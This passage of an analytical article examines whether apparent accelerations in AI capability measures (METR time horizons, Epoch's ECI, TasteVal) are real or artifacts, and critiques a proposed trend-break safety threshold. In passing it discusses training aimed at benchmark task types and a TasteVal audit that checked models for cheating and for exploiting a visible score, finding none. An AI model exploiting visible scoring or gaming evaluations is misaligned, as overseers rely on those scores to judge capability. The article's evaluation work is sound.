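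### Training aimed at the tests

Developers can also raise several series at once by training for the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all with public topics. A developer that trained on similar work could raise its models' horizons, sometimes without intending to.

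Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10% when METR used only private tasks, which is mildly reassuring. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose much larger drop came almost entirely from a few public machine-learning research tasks. The success rate on one of them rose from 0% with Opus 4.5 to 100% with Opus 4.6. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

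Keeping tasks private prevents models from memorising the answers, but developers can still train them on the same type of problem. Such training also produces real skill. If models became much better at short, well-specified coding tasks, a faster-rising horizon would correctly reflect that improvement, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a general acceleration.

### The wrong shape of trend

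An analyst can also create a common-mode artifact by fitting the same wrong shape to every series. Suppose two series speed up smoothly over the same four years, one from 8 to 16 points a year and the other from 3 to 5. If the analyst fits two joined straight lines to each, the best break date is exactly two years in for both, as long as the observations are evenly spaced. The first series seems to go from 10 points a year to 14, and the second from 3.5 to 4.5. The break dates match only because the two records start and end at the same time.

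Epoch's ECI record ran from December 2021 to December 2025, so its midpoint was December 2023. This is four months before the estimated break and well inside the confidence interval. A gradual acceleration could therefore have produced much the same result. To check, an analyst can move the start of the record and see whether the break date moves with it.

The acceleration may also be real but temporary. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after the acceleration, but growth would probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A single straight line after 2024 would then also be wrong, and every series that depended on reinforcement learning would seem to break downwards at the same time.

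In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) propose a more radical alternative, an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid), which they fitted to the horizons of 15 record-setting models. They estimated that growth in minutes peaked on June 6, 2025, the curve's inflection point. METR had rejected this kind of curve because it saw no slowdown, and because small changes in the early part of a sigmoid can imply very different ceilings.

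The sigmoid had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid to horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives less weight to the largest ones. Both errors were also calculated on the data used for fitting, so they don't show which curve predicts new data better.

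Later models have exceeded the sigmoid's implied ceiling. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the frontier horizon was around 100 minutes in June 2025 on the old suite, so the implied ceiling is roughly 200 minutes. METR later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's lowest estimate for that model, which corrects for noisy task lengths and excludes public tasks, is still more than five hours.

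In Ge and colleagues' second model, an AI system's horizon depends on the product of two sigmoids, one for base capabilities and one for reasoning. They estimate inflection points of November 2024 for base capabilities and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning kept overall growth going while base capabilities levelled off. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. In its November update, METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, which counts against the forecast, although only a few months had passed. Ge and colleagues present the forecast as a plausible alternative rather than a firm prediction.

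METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If so, using that period as the baseline would make any later acceleration look larger than it was.

### How to check for an artifact

One check is to recompute all the horizons using only the 102 unchanged tasks that METR's old and new suites share. This would work for the 2024 break, when even the best models still failed many of the tasks, but it would work poorly for 2026 because the shared set contains fewer long tasks. The equivalent for the ECI is to use only benchmarks with informative scores from both before and after the suspected break.

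Analysts can also leave out one benchmark at a time and refit the index. This shows whether the break depends on a single test, but it can miss a problem that many tests share. Suppose ten similar benchmarks together create a false slope change of 7 points a year. If they contribute equally, removing one lowers the change by only about 0.7 points, while removing all ten eliminates it. Analysts should therefore also leave out whole groups. METR does this when it compares curves, leaving out each family of similar tasks in turn and predicting the results.

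A negative control is a series that a real change should affect but the suspected artifact would not. WeirdML V2 is a weak negative control because its early record is short. Data from actual work would depend less on benchmark design. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% by the autumn. But OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they assign. The figures also begin too late to test the 2024 break.

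Anthropic's version of the ECI showed a 1.9-fold acceleration from October 2025. On OpenAI's internal version, progress since August 2025 has been 16.4 points a year, 1.17 times the 14 points a year on Epoch's index since late 2024. If some change in benchmarks had inflated growth on every index of this type, it should have inflated OpenAI's too. The difference suggests a cause specific to Anthropic, either its models or its internal tests. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that informed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

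Retesting old models is the most direct check for measurement changes. A model with fixed weights doesn't improve, so any systematic change in its score comes from the test. Testers can only do this before the developer withdraws the model. METR ran GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks just in time, but had to use the old testing software.

When a method changes, testers should run the old and new versions side by side on models from the whole period. METR's published table gives both horizons for seven models. The new horizons are only 4% lower on average, but the two series can't simply be joined, because the two oldest models fell sharply and the five newer ones rose. A line through the seven changes rises by about 0.55 doublings a year (95% confidence interval roughly 0.1 to 1.0). The old suite showed growth of 2.2 doublings a year since 2023, so the new tasks could have raised measured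 growth by anywhere from about a twentieth to nearly half.

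## When a joint break is more credible than a single alarm

An alarm in an AI progress series has three possible explanations: AI progress changed, an artifact common to several series shifted the measurements, or ordinary noise crossed the threshold by chance.

### Three explanations of an alarm

Take an invented case. Before looking at the data, an analyst gives a real shared change a 5% probability, an artifact 5%, and neither 90%. Each series signals with a probability of 60% after a real change and also after an artifact. If neither has happened, each series still gives a false alarm 10% of the time. For one alarm in one series, the analyst multiplies each prior by the chance of an alarm:

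real change: 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.03

artifact: 0.05 · 0.6 = 0.03

chance: 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09.

These add up to 0.15, so the probability of a real change is 0.03/0.15, or 20%. The same calculation works for three series:

| What the analyst sees | Real change | Artifact | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One series checked, one alarm | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Three checked, one alarm | 6% | 6% | 88% |
| Three checked, two alarms | 32% | 32% | 36% |
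| Three checked, three alarms | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Three alarms, correlated noise | 27% | 27% | 45% |

All the rows except the last assume independent errors. The last row assumes that noise sets off all three alarms together 2% of the time instead of 0.1%, roughly as a residual correlation of 0.6 would. That row slightly understates the probability of a real change, because correlation also makes the alarms coincide more often after a real change. Correcting for this raises the probability to about a third.

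An alarm in only one of three series raises the probability of a real change from 5% to just 6%, because the lack of alarms in the other two is evidence against a change. The 20% figure applies only if the analyst had no other series to check.

Real change and artifact are equally probable in every row. Their relative odds are

(prior of real change / prior of artifact) · (chance of these alarms after a real change / chance of them after an artifact).

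Agreement among the series removes chance as an explanation, but it can't separate a real change from an artifact that would set off alarms in every series just as easily. The likelihood ratio between the two is then 1, so the odds stay where they started. If they started even, the probability of a real change would still be 50% after alarms in all of a hundred series.

### What a negative control is worth

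Suppose an analyst has seen three independent alarms, puts the probability of a real change at 48%, and checks a fourth series. If the same artifact could also move that series, another alarm raises the probability only to 50%. A negative control, which the artifact could not move, is much more informative. If it signals 60% of the time after a real change and 10% of the time otherwise, an alarm raises the probability to 85%, and silence lowers it to 29%.

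Much depends on the quality of the control:

| Negative control | If it signals | If it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% power, unaffected by the artifact | 85% | 29% |
| 20% power, unaffected by the artifact | 65% | 45% |
| 60% power, but the artifact sets it off 30% of the time | 66% | 34% |

A control series with only 20% power would usually miss a real change, so finding no break in it is weak evidence that nothing changed. WeirdML V2, on which Epoch AI found no acceleration, is one such low-power control. Analysts should work out a control's power before looking at its result. Otherwise they may treat the control as decisive if it agrees with the other series and dismiss it as too weak if it doesn't.

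### What makes agreement persuasive

The calculation assumed that the analyst chose the three series in advance. If the analyst instead follows ten independent series and announces a joint break whenever at least three of them signal, noise alone would trigger an announcement 7% of the time. The probability of a real change after an announcement would then be about 30%, not 48%. If exactly three of the ten had signaled, the probability would be 4%, which is lower than before the analyst looked. A report that three series agree therefore means little unless it also lists the series that did not signal.

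The joint false-alarm rate matters more than the rate for each series. If each series has a 0.6 chance of detecting a real break and a 0.1 chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, each further alarm multiplies the odds that the break is real by 0.6/0.1, or 6. Correlated errors reduce this factor, just as a correlation of ρ between series limits their average to the evidence of at most 1/ρ independent series.

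A joint break adds the most credibility when the series are prone to different measurement errors. A benchmark index is vulnerable to changes in tests and scaffolds, revenue to changes in prices and accounting, and a survey to the wording of its questions, so a single artifact is unlikely to move all three. Checking the measurements can have a similar effect. If retesting old models lowers the prior probability of an artifact from 5% to 1%, the probability of a real change after three independent alarms is 78%.

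The breaks should match in date and size. If false alarms are equally likely in any of ten quarters, three independent ones will fall in the same quarter 1% of the time. Alarms from a real shared break would coincide much more often, unless its effects arrive in stages. But a new test suite can also shift several series at once when it launches, so matching dates are better evidence against chance than against an artifact. Sizes can be more revealing, because faster growth in general capability should speed up every series by about the same factor. A much larger change in one series would need its own explanation.

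### When one good series is better than three weak ones

Suppose three series each have 30% power, a 10% false-alarm rate and a residual correlation of 0.6. If all three raise an alarm, the probability of a real change is about 19%, no higher than after one alarm in the earlier example. After an alarm from a single series with 95% power and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability would be 46%. If that series' testers had also rerun old models and reduced the prior probability of an artifact to 1%, it would be 72%, compared with 48% when all three ordinary series raise an alarm.

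A single series needs a shift of about four standard deviations to be credible on its own, and averaging it with weaker series can hide the break. If one of four independent series shifts by four standard deviations and the other three by half a standard deviation each, the plain average moves by only 2.75 of its own standard deviations. Weighting each series by its expected shift would raise this to 4.1, so the three weaker series add almost nothing even with the best weights.

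A break in one series is more credible if the change is large compared with the series' noise, the testers measured old and new models the same way, and the claim is about what that series measures. Such a break can't show by itself that AI progress in general has changed.

### The TasteVal break

A recent alarm comes close to meeting these conditions. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results, a skill they call experimental research taste. Each model proposes experiments on eight machine-learning problems, and one separate AI agent writes and runs the code for every model. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the chip time a human expert needs to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needs. A model that takes 20 hours to match the score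 an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2.

The multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards (95% interval: 1.7 to 5.0 months). The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached a multiplier of 2.3.

Jaffe and Sherburn looked for the break with a Chow scan, an offline test that measures the improvement in fit with an F statistic. They applied it to the logarithm of the multiplier and tried every release date with at least three models on each side. The F statistic peaked at 26.5 on December 11, 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. They then repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand had a peak as high.

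The date is less certain than the break. Across resamples of the tasks and runs, the scan chose December 11 in 48% of cases and the date of a nearby release in most of the others. The interval for the doubling time includes this uncertainty, because the scan chose the date again in every sample. The break passed the 5% level in at least 91% of samples under every variation of the analysis settings except one, which left out the two newest models and gave 82%.

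Chance is therefore a poor explanation, and several kinds of artifact also look unlikely. Jaffe and Sherburn ran old and new models on the same tasks, so the break doesn't come from a change of test suite. They audited every run for cheating and found none in the official submissions of the leading models. They also hid the scoring method on four tasks, which roughly halved the multipliers of both Opus 4.5, from just before the break, and Opus 5.0, from well after it. Opus 5.0's lead was about 8-fold with the scoring visible and 9.5-fold with it hidden, so the growth doesn't seem to come from models learning to exploit a visible score.

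The choice of scale is a bigger worry. Jaffe and Sherburn also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares final scores regardless of how much compute a model used. It doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period. The scan of this series also peaked on December 11, but at only 7.2, and 12% of artificial series without a break peaked at least that high.

The two measures can diverge because scores usually rise quickly at first and then level off. Suppose the expert's score is 0.25 after 5 hours, 0.5 after 10, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that takes all 40 hours to reach 0.25 has a compute multiplier of 5/40, or 0.125. Raising its final score from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the multiplier to 0.25, and going from 0.9 to 1.0 also doubles it, from 0.5 to 1. If final scores steadily doubled every 14.6 months, the first of these improvements would take 14.6 months and the second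 only 2.2.

In the published results, the performance multiplier rose by 1.3 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the compute multiplier rose by 2. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 0.7 doublings and the compute multiplier by 3. Much of the break could therefore come from steady improvement along a flattening curve. The compute multiplier is still the right measure for a company that wants to know how much chip time a better researcher would save, but it is weak evidence that the models themselves began to improve nearly five times as fast.

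The performance multiplier serves as a negative control for this scale effect, and it has enough statistical power to count against a very large break. If final results had also begun to double every three months, they would have risen almost ninefold between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, but they rose 1.6-fold. A modest acceleration is harder to rule out because there are only 17 models and the intervals are wide.

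Reasoning effort may also have contributed to the acceleration. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier was 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest, a difference equal to about three and a half months of progress on the new trend. Jaffe and Sherburn ran nearly every model at its highest setting, so if newer models can think for longer, part of the acceleration came from using more computing power to answer.

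### Did anything else change in late 2025?

The public ECI did not break when TasteVal did. Epoch AI's frontier trend of 14 points a year continued through December 2025 and into the summer of 2026. A single score near the break would be weak evidence either way, since the 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, runs from 151.5 to 158.4 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. But if growth had doubled in December, the frontier would have been about 7 points above the old trend line by June, far more than the usual scatter.

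Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against each model's ECI score instead of its release date, and the break appeared at the same model. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it. If faster growth in general capability had caused the whole break, the number of points per doubling would have stayed the same. The multiplier's growth rate rose 4.7-fold when measured against time but 3.4-fold when measured per ECI point, so faster ECI growth explains a factor of only about 1.4.

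METR's findings at Anthropic point to a change of similar size. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. When METR added other developers' models, the acceleration fell from 1.9-fold to 1.4-fold. METR thinks the lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, but may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. October is close enough to December for a shared break, but six of the eleven models in TasteVal's later period are Anthropic's, so the two results are only partly independent.

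The time horizon series adds little evidence about when a break occurred. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the time horizon doubled roughly every three and a half months in 2025 and then jumped at the start of 2026, but the measurement behind the jump was unreliable. Growth was already fast before December, and one unreliable measurement isn't enough to show that it sped up.

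Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined revenue would grow faster as Anthropic's share rose, even if neither company changed pace. For example, if OpenAI grows 3.5-fold and Anthropic tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold when Anthropic starts with a tenth of it and 5.7-fold when Anthropic starts with a third.

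Together, these series support a modest acceleration in late 2025, perhaps 1.4-fold and somewhat more at Anthropic, but not a general acceleration anywhere near the 4.7-fold change in TasteVal's compute multiplier.

### A safety threshold based on a trend break

Whether a break is real could soon matter for regulation. AI companies publish capability thresholds, levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposed a common threshold for AI that automates AI research. A company would cross this threshold when a model made progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months.

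They would measure progress with the ECI. For a company's newest record-setting model and an earlier one, the rate is

r = (new score − old score)/(time between releases).

The company crosses the threshold if r is at least 5 times the baseline rate r₀ and the releases are at least three months apart. The baseline comes from a fixed period, such as 2024, so that an acceleration doesn't raise it.

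Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's version of the index. Mythos scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 about four and a half months earlier. That made r 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two Claude models released about a year apart, was 16.4 points a year. The ratio was 2.7, well short of 5.

The proposal doesn't set a false-alarm rate, but we can estimate one. Suppose each score has an independent error of 1.2 points, the scatter of the public ECI records. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.7. At 14 points a year, normal progress over three months is 3.5 points, and the threshold is five times that, or 17.5. Noise would have to supply the other 14 points, more than eight standard deviations, so it would practically never cause a false alarm. This depends on the three-month minimum, because for two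 releases 16 days apart, noise alone would push the ratio of actual to normal progress past 5 about 7% of the time.

The fivefold threshold misses too many real breaks. A company progressing at exactly five times the trend would cross it only half the time, because errors would push the measured ratio below 5 as often as above it. If the baseline were known exactly, a threshold of 2.5 would still produce only about one false alarm by chance per thousand comparisons.

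The threshold would also miss the acceleration that Anthropic's own policy describes, a doubling of the rate of progress. Anterola and colleagues chose five times the trend for three months because it produces the same extra progress as twice the trend for a year. In both cases, the company ends up 14 points, or one normal year's progress, above the old trend line. But a company that doubled its pace for a year would have a ratio of 2 and never cross the threshold. A rule based on accumulated excess, such as a CUSUM, would detect both.

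A lower cut-off would need much better control of errors because the two-model baseline is too uncertain. If each score had a standard error of 2 points, roughly what Gemini 3 Pro's interval implies, the 95% interval for the baseline would run from about 11 to 22 points a year. That uncertainty alone means Mythos's ratio could be anywhere from 2.0 to 4.1. Repeated testing would also make false alarms more likely. With the same errors and a cut-off of 2, a three-month comparison would give a false alarm 11% of the time. Twelve comparisons a year across several companies would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if they were independent. Even the more elaborate method of Ho and colleagues had a false-positive rate of 38%.

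A regulator would have to choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm across all the companies over a whole year. It could then set the cut-off by repeatedly simulating the complete procedure with realistic gaps between releases, re-estimating the baseline and refitting the index in each run.

Simulation would control for chance but not for measurement artifacts, so a company should also have to rerun its older models whenever the benchmarks, scaffolds or inference budgets change. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether progress on AI research benchmarks has sped up and whether growth in training or experiment compute has too. If the index and the research benchmarks accelerated but compute did not, automation would be a more plausible cause. TasteVal could serve as one of those benchmarks, but the regulator would have to choose the measure in advance, because the compute multiplier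 sped up 4.7-fold, close to the proposed threshold, while the performance multiplier from the same runs showed no significant change.
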